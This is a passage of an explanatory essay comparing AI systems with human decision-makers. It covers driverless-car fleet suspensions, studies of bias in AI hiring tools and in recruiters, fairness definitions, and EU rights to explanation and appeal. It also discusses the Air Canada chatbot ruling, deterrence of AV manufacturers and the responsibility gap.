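Three cars entering the same closure suggests a shared fault but does not prove one. If the signs and cones were confusing, human drivers may have made the same mistake, just as hard exam questions make unrelated models fail together. An investigator would need to know how many human drivers passed the closure and how many of them entered it.

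The shared software also made it possible to stop the whole fleet at once, whereas no authority could take every human driver who misreads traffic cones off the road within a week. California's order applied only within the state, but Waymo voluntarily suspended freeway rides everywhere it offered them. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, five of the company's 13 operating areas.

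A repair can reach every car just as quickly, which is the purpose of a software recall like the one that followed the school-bus violations in Austin. Officials would have to correct a similar habit among human drivers one person at a time, with fines, signs or lessons, and many would not change.

However, a repair that reaches every car can fail. Waymo had already taken corrective steps after similar construction-zone incidents on 18 May, according to Technopolis News, and the problem came back. November's suspension was its second halt to freeway rides in 2026. The department will keep its restriction in place until Waymo shows that it has corrected the fault. An update can also introduce a new fault into the whole fleet, so it is safer to try it on a few cars first.

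Stopping everything is an option only when there is something else to use. While Waymo's cars are off the freeways, passengers can take a taxi or drive themselves. Bommasani and colleagues raise the harder case of a hiring vendor whose software stops working for a long time, which could hold up recruitment at thousands of employers. An employer that has kept some recruiters can switch off a faulty tool the same day, but one that has dismissed them all may have to keep using it until the vendor fixes it.

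## Comparing bias

Recruiters may well be biased, as the manager said, but that doesn't show whether they are more biased than the tool, or biased against the same people. To find out, a firm has to compare the recruiters and the tool on the same groups, decision and definition of bias.

A comparison of bias can miss a gap if it uses the wrong groups. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment in which language models scored about 361,000 fictitious résumés with randomly assigned qualifications and names that signalled gender and race. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) summarises one result of the experiment, that a GPT model gave higher scores to women and lower scores to Black men. An auditor who compared only women with men would not learn that Black men did worse than other men.

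The decision being compared matters because a system may shortlist more women than men and still suggest lower salaries for the women. The definition of bias is the hardest of the three to agree on.

### Two definitions, two rankings

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified. A recruiter and a model each judge all 200 applicants.

| Invented example | Selected | Qualified but rejected | Unqualified but selected |
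|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter, men | 50 of 100 | 12 of 60 (20%) | 2 of 40 (5%) |
| Recruiter, women | 50 of 100 | 2 of 40 (5%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| Model, men | 58 of 100 | 6 of 60 (10%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Model, women | 42 of 100 | 4 of 40 (10%) | 6 of 60 (10%) |

If fairness means equal selection rates, the recruiter is fair and the model is biased against women. If it means equal error rates, the model is fair and the recruiter is biased against men, since she rejects 20% of the qualified men and only 5% of the qualified women.

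The model could not satisfy both definitions without becoming useless. If q is the share of a group that is qualified, t the share of qualified people whom the model selects and f the share of unqualified people whom it selects, the group's selection rate is

s = qt + (1 − q)f

When t and f are the same for men and women, the selection rates differ by the gap in q times (t − f), which here is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, or 16 percentage points. The rates are equal only if the same share of each group is qualified, or if t equals f, which means the model is equally likely to select qualified and unqualified people.

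Which definition is better depends partly on how people judge who is qualified. If they use a fair test of skill, equal error rates are a reasonable aim. If they use old performance ratings from managers who underrated women, a model could have equal error rates measured against those ratings and still repeat the managers' prejudice.

Résumé audits avoid that problem by defining bias differently. They change the name on an application, keep the qualifications the same, and check whether the decision changes. But a tool can pass such an audit and still select far fewer women, for example by rejecting everyone who has taken a career break. It is therefore a mistake to compare recruiters' audit results with a model's selection rates.

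### What fictitious applications reveal about employers

Keita and colleagues cite a review of more than 140 résumé experiments in 30 countries, which found widespread racial and ethnic discrimination that had changed little over time. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) provides the most detailed American evidence, and Bommasani and colleagues reused its applications. The economists applied for up to 125 jobs at each company, choosing jobs in different counties so that one prejudiced manager could not determine a company's result. For each job, they sent four pairs of applications, each pair with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name.

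In Kline and colleagues' study, employers contacted 24% of applicants within 30 days. A Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, or 9% of the Black applicants' contact rate, compared with 50% in Mullainathan's older résumé study. Kline and colleagues suggest that very large employers may be less biased, but also that the high contact rate, nearly three times that of the older study, may play a part. At a contact rate of 8%, the same 2.1 points would be about a quarter of the contact rate. A comparison between people and a model should therefore report how often each makes a favorable decision, as well as the gap between groups.

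The racial gap varied widely between companies. Its standard deviation across companies was 1.9 points, almost as large as the average gap, and the most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The average gender gap was close to zero, but its standard deviation was 2.7 points because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. For example, apparel stores tended to prefer women, and wholesalers of durable goods tended to prefer men. The contact rate was 0.6 points lower for applicants over 40. Membership of an LGBTQ club made no significant difference.

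A vendor who cites the national average is therefore using the wrong baseline for most firms. A company whose recruiters treat Black and white names alike has no racial gap for software to remove. The study also found much smaller gaps at companies that called applicants back from fewer phone numbers, a sign of centralised recruiting. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a biased firm might reduce its gap by centralising recruiting instead of buying the tool.

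Kline and colleagues infer that screening algorithms probably do not explain the differences between companies, because the companies' hiring websites ran on several vendors' systems and the gaps varied little from one vendor to another.

### The same test on language models

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) copied this design as closely as they could. They gave 14 language models 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real job postings and asked for a yes or no on whether to offer a phone screen. The candidates in each pair were identical except that one had a Black name and the other a white name.

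The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in 94% of pairs. In the rest, it chose the white name 953 times and the Black name 443 times, so the gap was

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.1%

This is the same gap in percentage points that Kline and colleagues found among employers. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the 12 newer models tested favoured women, by 0.2 to 5.8 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

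Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations of models, and suggest that developers' efforts to make models behave acceptably may have caused it. Only one of the models dates from before 2024, so there is little evidence about the older generation. The evidence that recent models seldom favour white or male names in this task is much stronger. Still, a model with a 3-point gap in favour of Black names is not less biased than an employer with a 2-point gap in favour of white names, because, as Gao and colleagues say, both fail to treat applicants equally.

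Keita's team found the opposite gender bias in a different task. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymised résumés, one for a man and one for a woman from each of six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary for each version. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%, whether it was told to act as an ordinary recruiter or as a senior expert. Gaps between races were less consistent.

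The two audits mostly used different models, and the men's and women's résumés in the salary study also differed in some wording. Still, an employer should not assume that a tool that shortlists women generously will also recommend fair salaries for them.

An average gap near zero can hide bias in models, just as it does in companies. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) summarises an experiment published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, in which six models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations. When models screened these résumés, the overall gender gap was close to zero, but the models favoured men in some male-dominated occupations and women in some female-dominated ones. A construction company that relied on the average might miss a bias against nearly all its female applicants.

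### People and models on the same applications

Few researchers have given people and models the same cases. Lippens did so in *Humans vs GPTs*, using a hiring task and three OpenAI models. The models selected more candidates and showed less ethnic bias than people did, and GPT-4 slightly favoured some minorities.

In *Human and LLM-Based Resume Matching* (Vaishampayan, Leary and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 and trained student raters scored 736 real résumés for work experience, skills, education and certifications. On work experience, the gap between Asian and white applicants was 0.77 standard deviations in the human ratings and 0.33 in GPT-4's. On certifications, the gap between men and women was 0.03 in the human ratings and 0.38 in GPT-4's. GPT-4's gap was the larger one in 11 of 20 comparisons, so the researchers' conclusion that GPT-4 showed no larger group differences than people is too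 simple. However, only three of the 20 differences between GPT-4 and the raters were statistically significant, and in two of those the human ratings had the larger gap.

These gaps may not be bias, because real applicants differ in experience and a fair rater would reproduce any real difference between groups. On work experience, the gap between Black and white applicants was nearly the same for people (0.54) and GPT-4 (0.49), which could mean that both were accurate or that they shared a prejudice.

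*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz et al., 2026) avoided this ambiguity by inventing applicants and varying their characteristics independently. About 500 Americans and 11 freely downloadable models rated how likely they would be to hire each one. People showed no significant preference by gender or race. The models preferred women. The Llama and Mistral models also preferred Black applicants, while the Qwen models slightly preferred white ones. In a German version about renting out a home, people rated transgender applicants about 0.2 points lower on a five-point scale than men who were not transgender. Most models given extra training to follow instructions rated transgender women the same as those men or slightly higher.

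Weeber and colleagues argue that these models appear free of prejudice against minorities because words such as "trans" prompt them to give the approved answer. As evidence, they cite a test in which a model should say that a question has no answer, but may fall back on a stereotype. All six instruction-trained models fell back on stereotypes about age, with scores of 17 to 38, where zero means no preference. Their scores for race were only 0.4 to 5.7, so the evidence of hidden prejudice is much stronger for age than for race.

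People may give approved answers too. The Americans in the survey showed no racial preference, whereas real employers in the study by Kline and colleagues did. The two results are compatible, because the survey participants were not professional recruiters and had no job to fill. But a survey is a poor human baseline for real hiring decisions.

Human decisions may also vary more from one person to the next. Abril, Rangel and Zanoni (2025), in *Documenting Differences Between Humans and AI in High-Stakes Decisions*, had 277 recruiters in Ecuador and agents built on GPT-4o-mini choose between pairs of similar candidates. On a scale of how closely each recruiter's choices matched the model's usual ones, the recruiters scored closer to random choice than to the model. The scale does not measure consistency, so the recruiters may have been following criteria of their own. But when a man and a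 woman are nearly equal candidates, a model that always makes the same choice will reject the woman every time if it has even a slight preference for men, while recruiters whose choices vary would select some of these women.

### The case for an algorithm that can be queried

The best argument for comparing AI to humans concerns finding and removing bias. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) point out in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that the law forbids discrimination, but that it is very hard to establish whether a person has discriminated. They concede that algorithms are opaque, even mathematically, but argue that investigators can still examine an algorithm's whole decision process, including the data and the goal its designers chose.

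Arithmetic supports them. Suppose an investigator sends an employer applications with Black and white names, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size d when the employer contacts a share p of applicants. The number needed with each kind of name is roughly

n = 16p(1 − p) / d²

With p at 24% and d at 2.1 points, the formula gives about 6,600 applications of each kind. A firm with four recruiters could never collect that many decisions about matched applicants, but a model could make them in a day. The formula also helps explain why Kline and colleagues, with at most 1,000 applications per company, could identify only 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants. They expect at least 22 of those 23 findings to be correct.

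The health-care algorithm that Mullainathan helped to investigate shows what such an examination can find. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained the scores, underlying data and later medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for a programme of extra care. The researchers called the scores unbiased if Black and white patients with the same score were on average equally ill:

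E[Y | R, white] = E[Y | R, Black]

Here R is the risk score, Y is a measure of illness and E is the average. The scores failed this test because, at the 97th percentile of risk, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, so Black patients had about 26% more conditions at the same score.

The disparity arose because the algorithm used spending as a stand-in for sickness, and Black patients, who had less access to care, cost less than equally ill white patients. The algorithm could therefore look accurate at predicting cost while seriously underestimating illness. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. According to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*, the researchers reduced the bias by 84% when they changed what the algorithm predicted.

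If doctors had picked the patients themselves, investigators would have had no written goal to criticise and no scores by which to match patients for comparison. They could still have partly examined the decisions by counting whom the doctors chose and how ill those patients were, but they could not have corrected a bias by changing one target.

The industry estimated that tools of this kind scored about 200 million Americans a year, but Obermeyer and colleagues say outsiders rarely get the data they had. Kleinberg and colleagues also say the benefits require the right rules.

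### New proxies and biases that tests miss

A model may discriminate without using a name, gender or race by relying on a proxy, a feature that tends to go with membership of a group. Deleting the obvious information therefore does not solve the problem. In experiments by the Manhattan Institute (2026), a think tank, most models slightly favoured women in decisions such as promotions. Removing the gender field reduced this preference but did not end it, probably because first names remained. In the study that Bot Mutiny summarises, a program could still identify a résumé's intended gender 81% of the time after the researchers removed direct references to gender.

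Adjectives can act as proxies too. In the salary study by Keita and colleagues, the men's résumés used words such as "decisive" and the women's used words such as "empathetic". When the researchers separated the effects of name and wording, the masculine wording raised the salary estimates in every model they tested this way, regardless of the name. They also cite work by Hofmann and colleagues in which models suggested less prestigious jobs for people who wrote in African American English.

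Human recruiters also rely on proxies, such as accent, which nobody can remove from a live interview. But a model may acquire new prejudices that no regulator has listed, which is close to Hill's worry about unfamiliar kinds of discrimination. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) describes a hiring game in which candidates belonged to made-up peoples called the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, all equally likely to succeed in every job. Human players who hired a Tufa as a doctor and got a bad result tended not to hire another, so they never learned that they were wrong. Language models formed such stereotypes more readily than people in the same game. This is evidence about systems that learn from feedback on their own hires. A fixed model that only reads résumés would not develop bias in this way.

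The 2026 essay *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* argues that models exaggerate the biases of the people whose writing they learned from, and that many of these biases grow with each generation. The audit by Gao and colleagues is a counterexample for hiring, at least within OpenAI's models, whose racial gap shrank from 2.1 points until it was no longer measurable.

Some biases appear only in conditions that a routine audit leaves out. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that six models scored women lower when a job posting used stereotypically masculine language, and that warmer language partly reversed the penalty. An auditor who tested one neutrally worded posting would have missed this. Fixes for bias can also fail in untested conditions. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which simple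 instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompts included realistic details about the job, and interview rates then favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 points. Pooling data can also hide bias. Bommasani and colleagues' records showed harm to Black and Asian applicants at particular positions, but not when all positions were pooled.

A recruiter who checks the model's suggestions may not notice the bias either. The 2026 essay describes an experiment in which people chose candidates with help from a moderately biased system and copied its racial preferences almost exactly, resisting only when the bias was extreme. The University of Washington (2025), whose researchers ran the experiment, notes that the AI suggestions were simulated and the résumés were written by AI. The result is still a warning to firms that rely on recruiters to catch a biased tool, because recruiters'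 decisions may no longer be an independent human baseline once they have seen its suggestions.

The human process is mostly no more open than the AI's in these respects. People hide their prejudices or don't know about them, and their behaviour also changes with circumstances. But researchers have spent decades learning which prejudices to test for in people, and have only begun to learn this for models.

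### Who can run the test

Vendors often refuse access. Aylin Caliskan, senior author on the Washington experiment, said that getting real hiring data is "almost impossible" because of privacy and sensitivity. This is a strong objection to vendors who claim their systems are transparent in principle.

Employers don't open their recruiters' files to researchers either, but Kline and colleagues did not need permission. They sent applications from fictitious applicants and recorded which employers called back, and anyone can do the same to a firm that screens résumés with software. The method measures the result of the whole process, whoever or whatever makes the decisions. However, the legal standing of organisations that gather evidence this way is unsettled in the United States. The method would also be difficult to use on a tool that scores video interviews or games, because somebody would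 have to play each applicant convincingly. Unless the vendor cooperates, an outside investigator may learn less about such a tool than about a recruiter who reads résumés.

### When human bias favours the model

The argument that "people are biased too" supports using a model if those people would otherwise make the decision, and if the model is less biased than they are on the same cases, by a definition of bias chosen in advance. The employer also needs the right to retest the model after every update, because the direction of its bias can change between versions.

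The firm with the recorded interviews has some of this evidence. In the experiment by Avery and colleagues, the tool's shortlists contained more women and more people from underrepresented minorities than the recruiters' did. These selection rates do not show whether the tool rejects equally good men and women at the same rate. The firm could check this by following up a sample of applicants from each group, including some the tool rejected. If the tool does well on that measure too, and the firm's own recruiters do worse, the manager has a sound reason to prefer the tool, even though it is not perfectly fair.

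In other cases, the reply shows only that both the recruiters and the tool need correcting. This is true if the tool learned from the recruiters' past choices, as Amazon's did. If the recruiters favour white applicants and the tool favours Black ones, switching from one to the other changes which applicants are disadvantaged. If every major vendor's model has the same bias, as *Monocultural Biases* (2026) warns after comparing models from ten providers, an applicant may face it at the next firm too.

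Correcting bias in both the recruiters and the tool can also take less work than choosing between them. The firm could hide names from its recruiters, have them score each answer against written criteria, and run the tool on the same transcripts with the names swapped. If swapping the names changed the tool's scores, the firm could raise that with the vendor. A gap between the recruiters' ratings of men and women would need more investigation, because the applicants' answers may differ, but the firm would have that problem whether or not it bought the tool.

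## Checking who answers for a decision and how it can be corrected

A firm that finds bias in its hiring tool, or in its recruiters, still has to decide what to do about the applicants it turned away. Accountability has six functions here: giving reasons, hearing appeals, compensating people for their losses, correcting the fault, deterring future faults, and blaming anyone who deserves it.

A human decision-maker can often take part in all six. A loan officer can explain a refusal, listen to the customer, change her mind and face a reprimand if she was careless. If a bank replaces her with software, it has to assign each of these jobs to someone. Comparing the software's error rate with hers will not show whether the bank has done this.

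Suppose Ana, who lives in the European Union, applies for a €5,000 loan. Her credit file wrongly lists an unpaid debt that belongs to another woman with the same name. At one bank, an officer reads the file and refuses the loan. At a second bank, software reads the same file and refuses the loan automatically. The two decisions are equally wrong, but Ana may have a much better chance of getting one corrected than the other.

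### Giving reasons

The officer can tell Ana about the debt, and Ana can answer that it isn't hers. Other things may have influenced the officer without her noticing, but the reason she gives is specific enough to check. If the second bank writes only that Ana's score was too low, she can't find the mistake.

EU law requires more than such a letter. In the leading case, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The company told her it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally, and claimed it could withhold the rest as a trade secret. An Austrian court saw clear signs that the information she received was false. That information showed her to have very good credit, while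 the actual profiling had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

The Court of Justice held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people in her position a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation must therefore be faithful, and it must also be concise and intelligible, which rules out handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the computation. In *A Transparent Decision-Making in the Digital Age*, Ramotti similarly argues that access to an algorithm's source code does not make a public authority's decisions transparent enough.

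The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) suggests telling people how far different data would have changed the result. Ana's second bank could do this by running her application again without the debt. If the software then approved the loan, she would know what to dispute. The officer can say that she too would have approved the loan without the debt, but nobody can rerun her judgement to check. An organisation that uses AI can therefore give better reasons than a person does, if the law or its own policy requires it to.

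Enforcing the right can be slow. An Austrian court ruled against Dun & Bradstreet in October 2019, but the city authority in Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. The questions that followed went to the Court of Justice, which did not answer them until February 2025. The case then returned to Austria, where a court still had to decide what the company must disclose.

One difficulty was how the woman could check whether an explanation was true. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted her to receive the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. The list could contain other people's data, and the company said its method was secret. The Court of Justice ruled that the company must give any disputed material to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see. The ruling also ended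 Austria's general rule of denying access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

The GDPR right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a company might try to avoid it by having an employee sign each refusal. A 2023 Court of Justice ruling makes this harder. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the firm receiving the score "draws strongly" on it.

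The EU's AI Act adds a right for people significantly affected by a decision that a person made with help from AI. They can ask the organisation to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* sets out. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that assessing people's creditworthiness counts as high-risk. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

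Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, but its practical effect is uncertain. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed many obligations for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended dates, the obligations for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027. The regulation did not postpone Article 86, but it did postpone the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, so a bank could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until that rule applies. Ana could reply that lawmakers postponed only the sections they named, and that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III. If her refusal was fully automated, she has a safer claim under the GDPR.

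### Whether legal reasons need a motive

Some lawyers think that no explanation from an AI system could be the kind the law requires. The dispute concerns the universal inscrutability argument, a version of the human comparison. According to this argument, brains are as inaccessible as AI systems, so the law should demand no more explanation for legal decisions made by AI than it already demands for those made by officials.

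*Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* (Slosser and Olsen, 2025) quotes and answers an objection by Sarid and Ben-Zvi, who argue that the comparison picks the wrong kind of opacity. Under administrative law, an official justifies a decision by giving her motivating reasons, the considerations that favoured it and that she actually took into account, not by describing her brain chemistry. People are not black boxes in this respect, because others can ask for their reasons and examine the decision in light of the answer. If an AI system has no motives, they argue, it has no such reasons to give.

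Slosser and Olsen reply that an official's motives are hidden too, and may have nothing to do with the decision's legal justification. An official who refuses a permit acts for an institution, and the law requires the institution's justification. If an AI system can produce a justification as good as a person's, they see no reason to care whether a motive lies behind it. They add that people tend to invent flattering explanations after the fact, which is a major reason the law requires decisions to be explained and reviewable.

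They are right that a court usually doesn't need to know an official's private feelings. But reasons that seem legitimate can hide discrimination. For example, a bank might reject some applicants because of debts that it overlooks in white applicants, and a court may then have to know why the bank treated them differently. American law recognises a similar point. *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”* (Babic and Cohen, 2023) cites a 1943 Supreme Court ruling that courts may uphold an agency's action only on the grounds the agency relied on when it acted.

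Slosser and Olsen would judge explanations by something like a Turing test, in which a machine passes if people cannot tell its answers from a person's. A persuasive but false explanation could pass. Slosser and Olsen recognize this danger and want institutions robust enough to guard against it, whether the explanation comes from a person or a machine.

In the discrimination case, a court needs a true account of what caused the refusals, and there can be one even if software has no motives. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling recognises a right to an explanation of the principles actually applied, and that right does not depend on a motive. Sarid and Ben-Zvi's objection is stronger where the law makes intention part of the wrong, as it does for fraud. A court would then have to look for the intention in the people who built, bought or used the system. The objection also fits Peters's point that stated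 reasons can bind the person who gives them, though a bank can bind itself to the reasons it sends to customers.

### Hearing an appeal

Ana returns to the first bank with proof that the debt belongs to someone else. The officer can read it, ask a question and reverse the refusal that afternoon. But the officer may be reluctant to admit a mistake, so a good bank would let a colleague hear the appeal.

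The second bank's software may have no place to enter the proof. The GDPR therefore gives customers the right to have a person intervene, to state their view and to contest the result when an automated decision is necessary for a contract or is based on their consent.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that such a second look matters even when a system is accurate. People who live under a system ask who made its rules, whether they can follow its reasons and how they can challenge it. Without answers, they see even a correct decision as arbitrary. Abiri cites research by Tom Tyler in which people were more willing to accept decisions, including unfavourable ones, when authorities explained them clearly. Abiri's proposals include short letters in plain language and an impartial review with published deadlines. The review should be able to change a faulty rule as well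 as the individual result.

However, whether someone accepts a decision is a poor measure of whether an appeal works. A courteous letter might persuade Ana to accept a refusal she should have challenged. For an appeal to work, the reviewer must be able to find and correct the mistake, which takes information, time and the authority to overrule the software. If the reviewer sees only Ana's score, has three minutes for each case and needs a manager's permission to disagree, Ana can appeal but the reviewer has little chance of correcting a mistake.

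The evidence on human oversight is mixed. In the University of Washington's hiring experiment, people largely copied the preferences of a moderately biased system, although they were free to ignore it. In the MASAI trial, radiologists with AI support found more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it. This is good evidence for combining people with AI, but it does not show that people reliably catch a system's errors, because the trial measured the joint result and not how often the radiologists corrected the software.

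A bank can measure how often its own reviewers catch wrong refusals by including some that it knows to be wrong among the cases they review. The share of refusals they overturn is not enough, because a reviewer who upholds 99% of refusals may be careless, or the software may be right 99% of the time. If a reviewer misses all of 30 planted errors, the 3/n rule puts the share she catches below about 10%, and customers should not have to depend on her review.

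### When the overseer takes the blame

An overseer with little control can still get most of the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone" because the overseer shields the company and its technology from blame, as a car's crumple zone shields the people inside from the force of a crash.

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Vasquez could have braked, and federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But they also faulted Uber for supervising its operators poorly and for doing too little to counter people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works.

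Companies also made scapegoats of their staff long before AI, as Courtney Nash's complaint about the label "human error" shows. AI adds a job that invites this, because someone who watches a system that is nearly always right has little to do until everything depends on her. If Ana's second bank gives its reviewer 200 refusals to check in a day, and she confirms Ana's by mistake, most of the responsibility lies with whoever set the quota. A vendor who says that "a human makes the final decision" should therefore be able to say how long that person has for each decision, what she sees and how often she catches planted errors.

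### Compensation and correction

Organisations are usually better able than individuals to pay for the harm they cause, so replacing a person with software need not make the victim less likely to be compensated. The main risk is that the organisation denies that the software's actions are its own.

Air Canada tried something close to this. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after the death of a grandmother, and the airline's chatbot suggested that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after booking. Employees later said that they could not. Moffatt claimed $880 in the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia (*Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, extracted in Hedley, 2024). The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In a passage quoted by Low (2024), the tribunal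 called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just part of the airline's website.

Thompson (2024), in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*, reports that the tribunal found Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded $650.88 in damages. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, sees the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Hedley cautions that it is a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, so it is weak evidence of what higher courts would do. Still, the tribunal treated a chatbot's bad advice much as the law would treat an employee's, and a customer who wins on that basis is no worse off than if an employee had given the advice.

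Ana could have trouble getting compensation from either bank, because she would have to prove that the refusal caused her a loss. The second bank might also blame the credit bureau that supplied the wrong debt or the vendor that wrote the software, since it relied on both. The law can spare her that dispute by making the bank liable to her and leaving it to recover the money from the others.

Software has its clearest advantage in correcting errors. If the officer fixes Ana's file, other customers with the same problem gain nothing unless the officer reports it. The second bank can search its records for every applicant the software matched to a namesake's debt, change the matching rule and run all their applications again. But it first has to treat Ana's complaint as a sign of a wider fault. If it just gives her the loan and closes the case, the other applicants will never learn why they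 were refused.

### Deterrence without a driver

The prospect of a reprimand may make a loan officer more careful, but it has no such effect on software. A penalty for the software's errors can deter only if it reaches someone who can change the software.

California's traffic law shows how a rule written for people can leave no one to answer for a machine's decision. When a driverless car broke the law, police had no driver to cite. New rules, announced in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), let officers issue a "notice of AV noncompliance" to the manufacturer. Officers have been able to issue these notices since 1 July 2026, and the company must respond within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). *New Calif. Law Gives Police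 a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* reports that state officials see the change as closing a long-standing enforcement gap.

The notices are not tickets, as Wheelfront points out, and carry no fine. An ordinary traffic fine would hardly trouble a large company anyway. To deter a company that saves an amount s by neglecting a fault, a penalty F that it expects to pay with probability q must satisfy

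qF > s

If fixing a fault costs $1 million and the chance of a penalty is one in five, a penalty below $5 million leaves the company better off doing nothing, unless it cares about its reputation or the harm itself.

As a stronger sanction, the same rules let the department limit the size of a company's fleet or the places, speeds and weather in which it operates. The department's order keeping Waymo's driverless cars off California's freeways was a restriction of this kind. The notices can support such restrictions because they record violations that caused no crash. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act is also meant to make a company answerable for how a self-driving car behaves, though the full framework is not yet in force.

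### The responsibility gap

Even if the law always found someone to pay, it might be unfair to hold that person responsible. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". The argument can be set out like this:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can sufficiently predict and control it.
2. A machine that learns may act in ways that neither its makers nor its users could predict or control.
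3. The machine itself cannot be responsible.
4. Therefore, nobody is responsible for some of the harm such machines do.

Later writers applied the argument to weapons. In 2016, for example, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof pointed out that an autonomous weapon might do something that looks like a war crime even though nobody acted with the state of mind the crime requires. She proposed making states pay for such harm, which would provide compensation but leave nobody guilty of a crime.

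A good reply to the first premise is that people can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing each instance. Ana's bank could not have known that its software would refuse her. But if the software makes 50,000 decisions a year and 2% are wrong, the bank can expect 1,000 wrong decisions a year. Its managers are responsible for using the software without a way to find and correct those errors.

In another reply, Wood (*AI, Trust, and Teaming*, 2026) compares users of autonomous systems in medicine and war to dog handlers. A handler cannot predict everything her dog will do, and its mind is opaque to her. She is still responsible because she chose to bring it and is supposed to know its abilities and limits. Wood treats the analogy as a starting point and accepts that it fails in some respects.

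A handler gets to know a particular dog by training and working with it, but an employee at Ana's bank may never have tested the software, and the vendor can replace it overnight with an update. It is fair to hold someone responsible in Wood's sense only if they have had the chance to learn how the system behaves and can decline to use it. In a bank, that person is more likely to be the executive who approved the purchase than the reviewer who works with the software's output.

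The replies do not remove the gap entirely. A system might fail in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed, even though everyone involved took proper care. The same can happen with people, as when a driver with no history of illness has a seizure and hits a pedestrian. In both cases the law can require insurance that pays the victim. Comparing the system to a human is a fair answer to someone who finds such a case intolerable only when a machine causes it, but not if the failures were foreseeable and the company avoided finding out about them.

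### What may be impossible to replace

Institutions can arrange for reasons, appeals, compensation, correction and deterrence, but some philosophers and lawyers think that blame is different. Babic and Cohen argue that blame and praise depend on the quality of a person's will, which others judge from the reasons she acted on. Common tools for explaining AI construct their reasons after the decision, and Babic and Cohen call these tools "insincere-by-design". Ana cannot learn from such explanations whether resentment is justified.

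Babic and Cohen prefer models simple enough for people to follow directly, such as short decision trees, even if they are sometimes less accurate. With such a model, Ana could see the actual reasons she was refused. But the model would have no more goodwill or malice than a neural network, so she still could not blame the decision-maker. If an officer refuses Ana because she dislikes immigrants, Ana can resent her, and the officer may feel ashamed and apologise. If software marks Ana down for her place of birth, she can blame the managers who failed to test it, but for carelessness rather than hostility.

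It is unclear how much Ana loses by this. She needs the loan more than she needs someone to blame, and blame is often misplaced even when a person made the decision, since their stated reasons may be false. The loss is more serious after a death. The philosopher John Danaher argued in 2016 that people want to find someone who deserves punishment for grave harm, and that robots would leave a "retribution gap" in which nobody does. This desire can be dangerous because it pressures prosecutors to charge the nearest human, who may be an overseer with little control.

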